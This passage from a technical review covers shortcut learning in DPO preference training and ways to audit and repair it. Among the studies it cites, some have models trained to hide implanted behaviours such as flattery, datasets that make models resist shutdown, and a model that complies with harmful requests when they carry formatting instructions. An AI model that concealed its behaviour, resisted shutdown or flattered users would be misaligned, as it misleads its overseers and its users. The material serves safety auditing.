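A neighbourhood audit can miss the shortcut in the same way. If the labels on 15 similar support pairs all favour the longer answer, a sixteenth label favouring a long, wrong answer looks more plausible. If one careful labeller chose the short, accurate answer instead, the audit would flag that pair. A judge who knew the delivery date could see that the label was right and keep the pair, but a developer who deleted all flagged pairs would remove some of the best evidence against the shortcut.

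A short trial run with DPO has the same problem, because it also relies on some pairs being hard to fit. Song and colleagues did find that the loss after 600 steps identified their flawed records somewhat better than the audit did (AUROC 0.71 compared with 0.66).

Many real shortcuts fall between these extremes because some labellers follow them and others do not. Song and colleagues audited HelpSteer2, a collection with ratings from 0 to 4, and found that a list of invented academic sources had the top rating, while a similar answer with invented statistics had a rating of 1. Gemini confirmed such contradictions in 18 of 70 flagged pairs of records and in 4 of 70 control pairs. Song and colleagues suggest that raters may reward fluent, well-formatted fabrications. A contradiction audit can catch such a habit if enough raters resist it.

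### Recording how each label came about

A developer who creates new labels can store the reasons along with them. Lyu and Rahmani (2026) did this for decisions about when a model should refuse a request in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*. A language model assigns a topic to the prompt and answers nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user wants step-by-step instructions and whether the response is a refusal. Eight written rules use the topic and answers to give each response one of five verdicts, and a fixed ranking of the verdicts determines the preferred response.

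Suppose a student asks how a dangerous chemical reaction works, but not how to carry it out. The rules classify a substantive answer as helpful compliance and a refusal as unjustified, so the answer is labeled as preferred. If the language model wrongly records that the student asked for a method, the rules classify the same answer as harmful compliance and the refusal as justified, so the refusal is labeled as preferred instead. The stored record shows which attribute caused the change, while an ordinary vote or a judge's verdict would show only that the refusal was preferred.

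Anyone can recompute the labels from the stored attributes without calling the language model again, but this shows only that the rules were followed, not that the attributes are right. A shortcut can still enter when the model assigns the attributes, for example if it tends to mark long answers as substantive. The errors may also concentrate in one subject. On 200 prompts with human annotations, the model produced a valid record for 192, and all eight failures were on harmful prompts about self-harm.

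Lyu and Rahmani trained a policy with DPO on 465 pairs labelled this way. Averaged over five runs, it refused 85% of 655 toxic prompts but also 41% of 1,319 harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones. These rates don't show whether the labels, the rules or the training caused the unnecessary refusals, but a developer can use the derivations to check the labels and the rules. The approach needs explicit rules for what makes an answer better, and it can't recover the reasons for votes that people have already cast.

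### Forecasting behaviour from the training data

The most ambitious check is to have a language model read the training data and predict how the trained policy will behave. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of more than 5,000 such prediction questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, including sycophancy and deception. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase one misbehaviour more than harmless fine-tuning would. The correct answers come from multiple-choice tests of the trained models.

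Leading models did poorly when asked directly for a forecast, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the task into steps. A model first investigates the dataset and writes a report on its harmful patterns. A second step scores how consistently the data push towards the behaviour in question and how broadly they push towards misbehaviour. A logistic regression then combines these scores with the usual frequency of the behaviour and the target model's tendency towards it before training. On stronger models and datasets that it had not been fitted to, this forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.80 and an accuracy of 69.7% on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative cases.

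That accuracy is the average of the share of real problems the forecaster catches and the share of harmless cases it clears. If both were 69.7%, it would miss about 30% of real problems and raise false alarms on about 30% of harmless cases. Only about 22% of the original test cases were real problems, so 1,000 such cases would produce about 153 correct alarms and 236 false ones. Although most alarms would be false, the forecaster could still be useful for deciding which datasets to examine more closely.

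To make harmful side effects hard to spot, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, generated 6,575 small datasets that look like ordinary training data but produce one of eight unexpected behaviours, such as acting distressed or resisting shutdown. When machine-learning researchers tried to name a behaviour produced by the data, in a study of 64 of these datasets, they were right in 63% of trials. Guessing would have been right in 50%, and the best model was right in 86%.

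The model picked the behaviour that the dataset was designed to produce in 57% of trials, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for guessing. This score is less impressive than it looks, because many datasets produced several behaviours and 67% of the datasets in the study made models resist shutdown. Anyone who always gave that answer would have outscored the researchers. Across the full collection, three model auditors all missed the intended behaviour in 20% of datasets. These results include no false-alarm rate, because the task was to say which behaviour a dataset would cause, not whether it would cause any. The miss rate may be higher than for ordinary data, because Ye and colleagues searched for datasets with effects that are hard to predict.

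Both studies used supervised fine-tuning. A forecaster for DPO would have to read the chosen and rejected answers together, because the policy learns from the difference between them. Reversing the labels in OLMo 3's single-pair data almost eliminated sycophancy, although the answers stayed the same. Reading the pairs one at a time may not be enough. Ye and colleagues describe an earlier method, logit-linear selection, that plants a trait by choosing a subset of an existing preference dataset. Each pair correlates only weakly with the trait, but the effect adds up over thousands of pairs.

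## Which checks on the trained policy would reveal a shortcut before deployment?

Developers can't be certain from the training data whether a policy will learn a shortcut, but they can test the policy after training. The default metrics in training tools are of little use for this because they all measure agreement with the preference labels, which reward the shortcut.

### Why the usual figures look normal

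In the support-desk set where all 200 conflict labels are wrong, the judge prefers the longer answer in every pair. A policy that ranks only by length, with a margin of 3 on each pair, has a DPO loss of 0.05. A policy that ranks only by accuracy can't get below 0.50, because a fifth of the labels contradict it. On held-out pairs from the same judge, the length policy scores 100% and the accuracy policy 80%. A developer who uses held-out accuracy to choose β, the learning rate or the stopping point will therefore tend to pick the policy that follows length most closely.

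The newer hotel task in *Selective Tie Learning* shows that a policy can learn a shortcut even when the labels are correct. Moya and colleagues tested the trained policy on three versions of the same 2,000 held-out pairs, changing only the irrelevant attributes, such as lobby size. They also ran the task once on Qwen3-4B, a larger model from another family.

| Irrelevant attributes in the test | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-4B |
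|---|---|---|
| Track quality, as in training | 97.8% | 96.1% |
| Carry no information | 73.4% | 60.9% |
| Track quality in reverse | 30.5% | 12.7% |

A developer who saw only the first row would conclude that both policies could tell good hotels from bad ones. The larger model did worse on the other two rows, but a single run can't show whether size was the reason.

### Accuracy on agreement and conflict pairs

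The useful test that takes the least compute is to measure the shortcut gap on pairs that trusted raters have relabelled and the policy has not trained on. It only requires the trained and reference models to compute probabilities for existing answers, so the policy doesn't have to generate new ones.

Suppose the policy ranks 80% of 400 agreement pairs and 70% of 400 conflict pairs correctly. The gap is 10 percentage points, and its 95% margin of error is

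$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{400}+\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{400}}\approx 0.060,$$

or about 6 points, so the true gap probably lies between 4 and 16 points. If a fifth of the pairs are conflict pairs, raters would have to judge about 2,000 random pairs to find 400 of them. But the two groups need not be equal in size. A random sample of 1,000 pairs, with 800 agreement pairs and 200 conflict pairs, gives a margin of about 7 points.

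A gap can also arise because the conflict pairs are harder. If the short, accurate replies in the sample are only slightly better than the long replies paired with them, a policy that ignores length will still make more mistakes on those pairs. Moya and colleagues avoided this by keeping the hotels the same and changing only the irrelevant attributes. The support desk could similarly write a short and a long version of both an accurate reply and a wrong one. The long accurate reply and the short wrong one would form an agreement pair, and the short accurate reply and the long wrong one would form a conflict pair with the same difference in accuracy.

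A negative gap after an attempted repair can mean that the policy has learned the opposite shortcut and now prefers short replies. Such a policy does well on conflict pairs but fails on agreement pairs, so a test with only conflict pairs would make the repair look successful. Moya and colleagues guard against this with the version of the test in which the irrelevant attributes carry no information, because a shortcut in either direction lowers accuracy there.

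### Margins on ties

A gap of zero doesn't rule out a shortcut. The earlier policy, trained on labels that were wrong in 10% of agreement pairs and 30% of conflict pairs, ranked both kinds correctly, but length could still decide its ranking when two responses were otherwise close.

Ties expose this directly. Take a reply with the right delivery date and a second version with two paragraphs of apology added. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the long version by 4 and that of the short version by 1, compared with the reference policy. With β at 0.1, the margin is

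$$0.1\times(4-1)=0.3$$

in favour of the long version. The calculation has to use these gains, not the log-probabilities themselves, because a long text has a low probability under almost any model.

Dividing a tie's margin by β shows how far training has moved the policy between the two answers. With β = 0.1, a margin of 0.3 means the policy's odds of writing the long version instead of the short one have risen by a factor of $e^{0.3/0.1}$, or about 20, even though that margin implies only a 57% chance that a judge would prefer the long version.

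Averaging the margins over many ties, always subtracting the short answer's reward from the long one's, shows which way the policy leans. Moya and colleagues use a measure without a direction, which they call counterfactual energy. For $N$ ties with margins $m_1,\dots,m_N$, it is

$$E_{\text{cf}}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}m_n^2.$$

If the policy favours the long version by 0.3 in every tie, the average margin is 0.3 and the energy, which is the mean squared margin, is 0.09. If it favours the long version by 0.3 in half the ties and the short version by 0.3 in the rest, the average margin is zero but the energy is still 0.09. Energy can therefore detect a preference that changes direction between subjects, such as a preference for bullet points that might reverse between code and maths.

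The hotel test paired each of 1,000 held-out winning hotels with four copies whose irrelevant attributes came from randomly drawn hotels, which gave 4,000 ties, or pairs of equally good hotels. The energy, which is the mean squared margin across these ties, was 27.38, so the typical margin (the root mean square) was about 5.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of 5.2 means a 99.5% chance of preferring one hotel in a tie over the other. In the emoji test, which compared safe answers with and without their emojis, the energy was 20.69.

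The test is valid only if the edit doesn't change the reply's quality. Cutting a reply to half its length may remove a warning the customer needed, and then the policy is right to prefer the longer version. Raters who don't know which version is the original should confirm that the two are equally good, which is easy with emojis but hard with tone or agreement with the user. Almost any edit also changes the log-probabilities a little, and these changes can't cancel out once they are squared, so the developer needs a baseline from edits that nobody expects to matter.

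Energy also depends on the overall size of the margins. If further training doubled every margin, the energy would quadruple but no ranking would change. This may explain why energy rose from 27.38 to 32.75 in the hotel task when Moya and colleagues continued training the original policy with 2,000 ties mixed into the data, even though accuracy with uninformative attributes improved from 73.4% to 86.9%. They conclude that the better accuracy doesn't show that the policy had become less sensitive to the irrelevant attributes. Comparisons between models have the same difficulty. Qwen3-4B had an energy of 22.21, lower than the Llama model's, although its accuracy fell much further when the attributes reversed. Dividing the energy by the mean squared margin on pairs that differ in quality would make such comparisons fairer.

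### Rewording the answers

A developer can paraphrase or translate both answers in each relabelled pair and rank them again. This tests for reliance on particular words, which made the implicit reward fail almost completely in the controlled experiment by Razin and colleagues. Paraphrasing also introduces errors and can blur real differences in quality, so the developer needs to compare the new rankings with those from an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs, or from raters who judge the new versions.

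Ordinary paraphrases keep a long answer long, so they don't reveal a preference for length. To test for one, the developer can have a language model rewrite both answers to the same length and layout. If accuracy then rises on pairs where style favored the worse answer and falls on pairs where it favored the better one, the original style was influencing the ranking.

### Grading what the policy writes

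Since a policy can rank answers well without writing good ones, the developer also has to test the replies it writes. The most informative prompts are those where taking the shortcut makes the reply worse. For the support desk, these are questions with a one-line answer, such as the delivery date of an order. One program can check the date in each reply against the order database, and another can count the words. Running the same prompts through the reference policy shows how much of any fault DPO added.

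Many qualities have no such check, and developers then rely on people or language models to compare the new policy's answers with another model's. If those judges like long answers, the comparison has to adjust for length. One way is to fit

$$\log\frac{P(\text{win})}{1-P(\text{win})}=a+b\,\Delta L,$$

where $\Delta L$ is the difference in length, and then report $\sigma(a)$, the estimated win rate for answers of equal length. Suppose the new policy wins 60% of comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.41. If its answers are always longer by an amount that adds 0.49 to the judge's log-odds, as in the earlier example of a judge who picks the longer of two equal answers 62% of the time, the adjusted log-odds are −0.08 and the win rate is 48%. The apparent improvement came from length. The adjustment corrects only for length, and it can also remove some credit that longer answers deserve for useful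 content.

Some faults appear only under particular conditions. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers released the fine-tuned version, the DPO version and the preference pairs. The fine-tuned model refused harmful requests almost every time. The DPO model also refused them on their own, but it complied in 7.63% of its answers when the request included a harmless formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. Standard safety tests would miss this because their harmful requests don't include such instructions.

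The training pairs behind this behaviour were mislabelled because GPT-4o had scored a reply that complied with a harmful request above one that refused. GPT-4o's rubric may have given credit for following instructions, though Xiao and Aranguri did not establish why it made these errors.

Rare behaviour takes many samples to find. One study drew 100 answers for each of 120 prompts. If each answer had a 7.63% chance of showing the fault, a tester who drew only 20 answers would miss it about 20% of the time.

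### Training a comparison policy

The test that takes the most work is to correct the labels that seem to reward the shortcut, then train a second policy from the same starting model with the same settings. If the fault disappears, the labels caused it. If it remains, it probably came from the reference policy or from labels that the developer did not correct.

Xiao and Aranguri used differences in OLMo 2's internal activations to rank all 378,341 of its preference pairs by how strongly each one pushed the model towards harmful compliance. They then removed the top 30,000 pairs, or reversed their labels, and repeated the DPO stage. For comparison, they did the same with 30,000 random pairs.

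| Change to the training pairs | Harmful answers | GSM8K (maths) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63% | 72.5% |
| Random pairs removed | 6.67% | 72.0% |
| Suspect pairs removed | 2.86% | 72.9% |
| Random labels reversed | 4.96% | 68.5% |
| Suspect labels reversed | 1.66% | 68.2% |

In this table, reversing random labels lowered the harmful rate by about a third, perhaps because noisier labels change the policy less. It also lowered maths performance about as much as reversing the suspect labels did. Without the random run, a developer might have attributed the whole drop in the harmful rate, and the loss in maths, to correcting the suspect labels.

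The runs also show roughly how much results vary by chance. Removing 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 random pairs gave harmful rates of 6.78%, 8.18% and 6.67%. A difference of one point between two policies could therefore be chance, but 2.86% is well below this range. Some harmful answers remained in every run, so either the ranking missed some of the responsible pairs or those answers also had other causes.

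The same method can show which models wrote the suspect answers. Xiao and Aranguri found that a few of the 20 models that supplied answers wrote a disproportionate share of the suspect ones. Removing all pairs from the four most over-represented models lowered the harmful rate to between 1.17% and 3.28%, depending on how they ranked the pairs.

Ranking the pairs took about 12 hours on one data-centre GPU and cost about $30. Each comparison also needs a full DPO run and access to the original data and the starting model. The model's developer has this access, but outside testers usually don't.

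### Looking for shortcuts that nobody has named

To use the tests described so far, someone must first name the shortcut or at least notice a bad behaviour. Evaluators can instead compare the policy before and after training and use the differences to choose what to examine.

The simplest version uses only written answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model described how each pair of answers differed, and the method grouped similar descriptions into hypotheses, such as "one model uses more tables". A judge then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. The researchers compared this method with one that looks for differences in the features of a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that some data checks use to suggest concepts.

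Both methods are good at finding changes in style. They found a shift towards structured formatting between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Both also found the harmful advice in a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice, although the hypothesis about it applied to only 3.4% of prompts. Only the language-model method detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

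In a third model, researchers had hidden an assumption that the user is female, and neither method found it. Few of the prompts could have brought it out, and the model rarely expressed it even in response to those. Kempf and colleagues note that their evaluation can't count the true differences that a method misses.

*Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method that compares two models' scores for each possible next token, rather than their written answers. In its simplest form, it ranks tokens by how often their score changes are among the largest. This suits DPO, whose implicit reward is a sum of changes in token log-probabilities. For example, a policy that had learned to write longer answers should give less probability to the token that ends an answer. The method detected hidden objectives in harder settings where an earlier method had failed. However, Kempf and colleagues found mainly formatting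 patterns with a similar token-level comparison.

Xiao and Aranguri provide the clearest evidence from a policy trained with DPO. For each prompt, they took the answers of the fine-tuned model and the DPO model, $r_0$ and $r_1$, and ran both through the fine-tuned model. They averaged its activations over each answer and subtracted:

$$v_{\text{behaviour}}=\bar a(r_1)-\bar a(r_0), \qquad v_{\text{pair}}=\bar a(y_w)-\bar a(y_l).$$

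The second vector does the same for the chosen and rejected answers of a training pair. If the two vectors point in similar directions, the pair may have contributed to the change in behaviour. This similarity was computed for a random sample of 350 prompts and 350 training pairs, and the results were grouped.

In one group, the DPO model had started to put section titles in bold, and in another it gave longer replies to greetings such as "Hi". A third group contained the compliance with harmful requests and the mislabelled pairs behind it. Nobody had specified any of these behaviours beforehand. A person still had to read the groups and decide which mattered, and there was no list of true changes to calculate a success rate from. The study covers one family of models.

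*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often audits identified behaviours that had been deliberately hidden in models. It used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or deferring to users, and each trained not to admit it. An auditing agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each version and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

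| What the agent could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat and answers with a prescribed opening | 51.6% |
| Chat and generated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

For the techniques in the last three rows, a helper model wrote a varied set of inputs for the agent. Without that help, these techniques did no better than chat.

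Tools that read or alter the model's activations were less useful. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders hardly helped with any of the models.

The results for individual behaviours matter more for DPO. The agent reliably found flattery through ordinary chat, because the models flattered users in everyday answers. It found deference to users in only 17 of 64 audits with chat, but in 41 of 64 with Petri, which holds multi-turn conversations. Developers worried about sycophancy should therefore test conversations in which the user pushes back.

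These rates don't transfer directly to a shortcut learned from preference labels. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted the behaviours by supervised fine-tuning and trained the models to conceal them, which made the audits harder. An accidental preference for long answers would be easy to see. But a shortcut learned from noisy labels may be much weaker than an implanted behaviour. Every model also had an implanted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would flag a sound model.

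### Which faults the tests catch

| Fault | Test that can reveal it | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| The shortcut outweighs quality | Shortcut gap | Raters with the same bias as the labels |
| The shortcut decides close calls only | Margins on ties | Edits that also change quality |
| The policy depends on particular wording | Ranking reworded answers | Rewrites that keep the same cue words |
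| The policy's own replies get longer or more agreeable | Graded answers on conflict prompts | Prompts where the shortcut and quality agree |
| Faulty labels cause a known bad behaviour | Comparison policy | Chance variation between runs |
| The shortcut has no name yet | Model comparison or a blind audit | Prompts that don't bring it out |

Implicit rewards can fail to reveal a habit that the policy had before DPO, because they measure only changes from the reference policy. If the policy inherited a strong preference for long answers, the shortcut gap and the margins on ties can both be zero, and comparing the models before and after DPO would also show no change. Only a test of written answers against an outside standard, such as the order database, would find the fault.

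Some faults can escape every test. If raters mistake confident prose for accuracy, they will sort the pairs wrongly, accept unequal answers as ties and give good grades to false answers. Automated checks help only where a program can recognise a right answer. Testers can also miss a rare fault. If it affects one answer in 100,000, a tester who reads 10,000 answers has about a 90% chance of missing it. A policy may also depend on a feature that never varies in the test, such as the name of the company's only product, and this fault could stay hidden until the company launches a second product.

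## Does repairing the data or the loss restore reliability?

A developer who has found a shortcut can change the training pairs or the loss. The noise-corrected losses described earlier help only partly because they leave systematic errors in place. Drawing answers from more models weakens a shortcut without removing it. Tie training and length penalties target the shortcut itself.

### Tie training

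Ties can serve as training data as well as a test. For each tie, such as the same accurate reply with and without two paragraphs of apology, the developer flips a coin to decide which answer to label as chosen. The developer then mixes these pairs with the ordinary ones and runs DPO with its usual loss. Moya and colleagues call this tie training.

When two replies are equally good but differ in length, the developer has to label one as chosen by coin flip, so that favouring either length doesn't lower the average loss. Suppose the policy favours the long reply by a margin of 3. Its loss is 0.05 if the long reply is labelled as chosen and 3.05 if the short one is, or 1.55 on average. With a margin of zero, the loss is 0.69 either way, so training pushes the margin towards zero. If the developer always labelled the short reply as chosen, the policy would learn to prefer short replies instead.

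In the linear theory, ties add nothing to $\mu$, the average difference between chosen and rejected answers, because the coin flips cancel out. They add only to the shortcut's entries in the second-moment matrix $\Sigma$. Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of ordinary pairs in the mix, $\lambda_0$ the average squared difference in the shortcut within ordinary pairs, and $\sigma^2$ the same quantity within ties. Moya and colleagues show that, under some conditions, tie training multiplies the shortcut's weight by at most

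$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0+(1-\alpha)\sigma^2}.$$

Adding 429 ties to 1,000 ordinary pairs gives $\alpha = 0.7$. If $\lambda_0 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 5$, the factor is 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 0.32.

In the earlier example with accuracy and length, the weights after tie training solve

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1+\frac{(1-\alpha)\sigma^2}{\alpha}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\tilde\theta_q\\ \tilde\theta_s\end{pmatrix}=\frac{2}{\beta}\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\ 0.15\end{pmatrix}.$$

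With the same 429 ties, the weight on length falls from 1.33 to 0.35, slightly below the formula's limit of 0.42. The weight on accuracy rises from 3.33 to 3.83, because DPO had been using length partly in place of accuracy to predict the labels. More ties would move the accuracy weight towards 4, the value DPO would learn without length as a feature.

Moya and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with five quality features and five shortcuts. As they added ties, the quality weights moved about 80% of the way to the weights DPO learns without shortcuts. Their general proof needs an extra condition because, with several shortcuts, a badly designed set of ties could push the policy further towards some of them.

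### What tie training did to the hotel policy

For the hotel task, Moya and colleagues built each tie from two hotels of nearly equal utility. They gave one hotel, picked at random, the most attractive value for every irrelevant attribute and gave the other the least attractive. Ordinary pairs made up only 30% of the training mix, a ratio they had not tuned.

| Test set | Ordinary DPO | With ties |
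|---|---|---|
| Same correlation as in training | 92.25% | 92.40% |
| Correlation removed | 74.00% | 82.85% |
| Correlation reversed | 64.20% | 86.70% |

Tie training recovered most of the accuracy lost to the reversal without reducing accuracy on the original mix. But the policy still used the irrelevant attributes. It lost almost 10 points when they carried no information, whereas a policy that ignored them should score about the same on all three tests.

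In the small neural network, making a quarter of the pairs ties reduced the shortcut gap from about 70 percentage points to 45 and raised accuracy on the reversed test from about 25% to 70%. If the reversed test consists almost entirely of conflict pairs, these results are inconsistent, because a 45-point gap would put accuracy on agreement pairs at an impossible 115%. However, the gap was measured with 50,000 training pairs and the reversed-test accuracy with up to 128,000. Ties had little visible effect in small training sets, so the gap may have been smaller in the larger runs.

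### Choosing which ties to add

A tie helps only if the policy currently prefers one of its two answers. *Selective Tie Learning* therefore trains a policy with ordinary DPO first, uses that policy to score a pool of candidate ties, and then trains again from the original model with the best ties added. Moya and colleagues build each candidate by editing a chosen answer, for example by deleting its emojis.

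They compare two ways of scoring. The first estimates a tie's influence, which is how much training on it would reduce the policy's overall reliance on the shortcut. For a log-linear policy with $N$ ordinary pairs, the influence of a tie with margin $m$ is

$$A=\frac{\beta}{2N}\tanh\!\left(\frac m2\right)\times(\text{alignment}).$$

The tanh term measures how strongly the tie pushes on the policy, and the alignment measures whether that push still reduces reliance on the shortcut after the other weights have adjusted. The alignment can have the wrong sign, so some ties increase that reliance. In simulations with log-linear policies, the formula correctly predicted in 99.8% of cases whether a tie would help or hurt.

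Computing the influence requires gradients and an estimate of the loss's curvature, which takes a lot of compute for a language model. The second method instead ranks ties by their absolute margin. If the shortcut differences follow a bell curve with the right shape, the expected influence of a tie with margin $m$ is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, which increases with the absolute margin. A tie with a margin of 3 should then help about 60 times as much as one with a margin of 0.3.

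The next table shows how many ties chosen by margin ranking were needed to match or beat a larger number of randomly chosen ties on the reversed test.

| Model and task | Ties picked by margin | Randomly chosen ties |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear policy, simulated features | 100 | about 300 |
| Small neural network, simulated features | 500 | 1,500 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, hotels | 300 | 750 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, emojis | 500 | 750 |
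| Qwen3-4B, hotels | 500 | 1,000 |
| Qwen3-4B, emojis | 500 | 750 |

The compute-intensive influence score rarely did much better than the margin. It did slightly better with Qwen on hotels at 500 ties (66.2% against 62.6%) and worse with Llama on emojis. The Llama results are averages of three runs, but the Qwen results come from one.

Training on all 2,000 ties in the pool removed most of the problem on hotels but only part of it on emojis. Llama scored 97.9% on hotels with the original correlation, 95.8% with no correlation and 95.3% with the reversed one, so the irrelevant attributes had almost stopped mattering. On emojis, the corresponding scores were 92.6%, 84.0% and 75.5%. The emoji policy also scored 3.5 points lower than ordinary DPO with the original correlation, because it relied less on a feature that did predict the labels there.

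Whether continuing to train the hotel policy worked better than starting again depended on the number of ties. With 100 selected ties, the continued run reached 67.3% accuracy on the reversed test, against 55.9% for a fresh run. With all 2,000 ties, the continued run reached only 80.2%, against 95.3% for the fresh run. Counterfactual energy, the mean squared margin on ties, fell from 27.38 to 0.48 in the fresh run but rose in the continued one.

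The savings in computation are modest because the policy has to be trained with DPO twice and 2,000 ties are few compared with 5,000 ordinary pairs. The savings would matter more if people had to check every tie, because a developer could then generate many candidates automatically and ask raters to check only the highest-ranked ones.

That check would be essential for natural text, where a large margin may mean either that the policy relies on the shortcut or that the edit damaged the answer and the policy correctly scored it lower. In the second case, ranking by margin would put pairs that are no longer ties at the top. This was very unlikely in the experiments because the edits changed only emojis or attributes that the utility formula ignored.

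### Penalising length in the loss

Park and colleagues left the data alone and changed the objective. They subtract a fixed cost $\gamma$ for every token of an answer $y$ with $|y|$ tokens, so the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\gamma|y|\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The derivation of DPO then goes through as before. The best policy for this objective satisfies

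$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)+\gamma|y|,$$

and putting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives the length-regularised loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(\text{margin}+\gamma\,(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big).$$

The loss attributes part of each label to a preference for length and trains the policy to fit only the rest. At the start of training, an ordinary pair has a weight of 0.5 in the policy's update. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the weight is 0.20 if the chosen answer is 140 tokens longer and 0.80 if it is 140 tokens shorter. The penalty therefore gives more weight to pairs whose chosen answer is shorter, but it never reverses a label.

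If the raters' bias is proportional to length, a per-token penalty $\gamma$ that matches it removes the bias exactly. The judges who pick the longer of two equally good answers 62% of the time have a bias of 0.49 in log-odds. If the longer answer has 100 extra tokens, the right penalty is 0.0049 per token. With β at 0.1, a policy that wrote the long answer 10% of the time before DPO would still do so at the optimum, compared with 94% without the penalty.

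But β also magnifies mistakes in the penalty. If the penalty is twice the right value, the optimal policy would write the long answer less than once in 1,000 attempts. Measuring the bias on ties gives only a rough starting value for the penalty. If the 62% comes from 200 ties, its 95% interval is so wide that the penalised policy could write the long answer anywhere from under 1% to nearly 70% of the time. The developer therefore has to adjust $\gamma$ by looking at the policy's replies.

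In the two-feature theory, ties don't carry this risk, because they can shrink the weight on length but not reverse it. When accuracy already explains the labels and length has no weight, ties leave the settled weights unchanged, whereas a length penalty would teach the policy to favour short answers.

Park and colleagues tested the penalty on the same dialogue and summary datasets on which ordinary DPO had doubled answer length. With $\gamma$ at 0.01 for dialogues and 0.05 for summaries, average length stayed much closer to the fine-tuned model's, though it still rose slightly. Answers longer than any in the training data largely disappeared.

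Policies trained with a low β and a length penalty won more comparisons than high-β policies whose answers were equally short. They had also moved further from the reference policy, which suggests that the high β had suppressed useful changes along with the extra length. The tests scored 256 answers per policy and did not check accuracy directly, so they don't show whether a support desk's policy would give more accurate delivery dates.

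### Several shortcuts at once

A repair aimed at one shortcut can strengthen another. Suppose chosen answers lead by 0.15 in both length and headings, the two features have a cross moment of 0.8, and quality plays no part. With β at 0.1, DPO gives each feature a weight of 1.67. Adding enough tied pairs that differ only in length would bring the length weight to zero but raise the headings weight to 3.0. An answer one unit longer with one unit more headings would lose only a tenth of its advantage, from 3.33 to 3.0.

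Some ties have to vary length and headings separately. If every tie compares a long reply with headings to a short one without, training only pushes the sum of the two weights towards zero, so the policy could still favour headings and penalise length by the same amount. Varying the features separately takes more pairs for each feature on the list.

Park and colleagues note that their derivation works for other penalties too, so a developer could subtract a cost for each of several features:

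$$-\log\sigma\Big(\text{margin}+\sum_k\gamma_k\big(f_k(y_w)-f_k(y_l)\big)\Big),$$

where $f_k$ counts, say, tokens, headings or emojis. The costs have to be estimated jointly. If raters give a bonus of 0.3 for length and 0.3 for headings, and the two always occur together in the ties used for measurement, the developer sees one bonus of 0.6. Charging all of it to length would leave the policy favouring short replies with headings over long plain ones, although raters like both equally.

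Both approaches still depend on a list of shortcuts, though Moya and colleagues argue that tie training does not strictly need one. If the shortcut is unknown, they suggest varying plausible candidates, such as verbosity and style, or pairing answers written for other prompts. RRM, a method for training explicit reward models, uses the second kind of pair. For a question about a late order, it might pair two replies about different customers' refunds and treat them as equally useless. Because the replies differ in many ways, nobody has to specify which differences are shortcuts.

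In *Selective Tie Learning*, however, Moya and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover these pairs. Answers to different prompts generally differ in quality features as well as shortcuts, so the random labels also affect the quality weights. If one refund reply is clear and the other is garbled, for example, the random labels could train the policy to ignore clarity. The researchers have not compared the two kinds of tie in experiments.

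### When the labels reward worse answers

The hotel and emoji labels always followed quality. The harder case is the support desk's 1,000 pairs in which all 200 conflict labels are wrong and length predicts every label. Neither study tested a language model on such data, but the log-linear policy suggests what to expect.

As before, score each difference in an ordinary pair as +1 or −1. Let $a$ and $b$ be β times the weights on accuracy and length, $t$ the number of ties per ordinary pair, and $d$ the difference in length within a tie. The loss is smallest when

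$$0.8\,\sigma(-a-b)=0.2\,\sigma(a-b)=\frac{t\,d}{4}\tanh\!\left(\frac{d\,b}{2}\right).$$

The policy ranks conflict pairs correctly once $a$ exceeds $b$. That takes about 890 ties if the answers in each tie differ by one unit of length, but only about 150 if they differ by three. As the number of ties grows, $b$ approaches zero and $a$ approaches log 4. Tie training can repair some datasets in which every conflict label is wrong, because it removes the effect of length and accuracy still predicts 80% of the labels.

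Controlling for length can't supply evidence about quality that the labels lack. The weight on accuracy then settles at $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of labels that pick the accurate answer. If half the pairs were conflict pairs and all their labels were wrong, $p$ would be one half and the policy would learn nothing about accuracy. If $p$ were below one half, the policy would learn to prefer inaccurate answers. The calculation also assumes that the policy can recognise accuracy, so a model that can't look up orders would gain much less.

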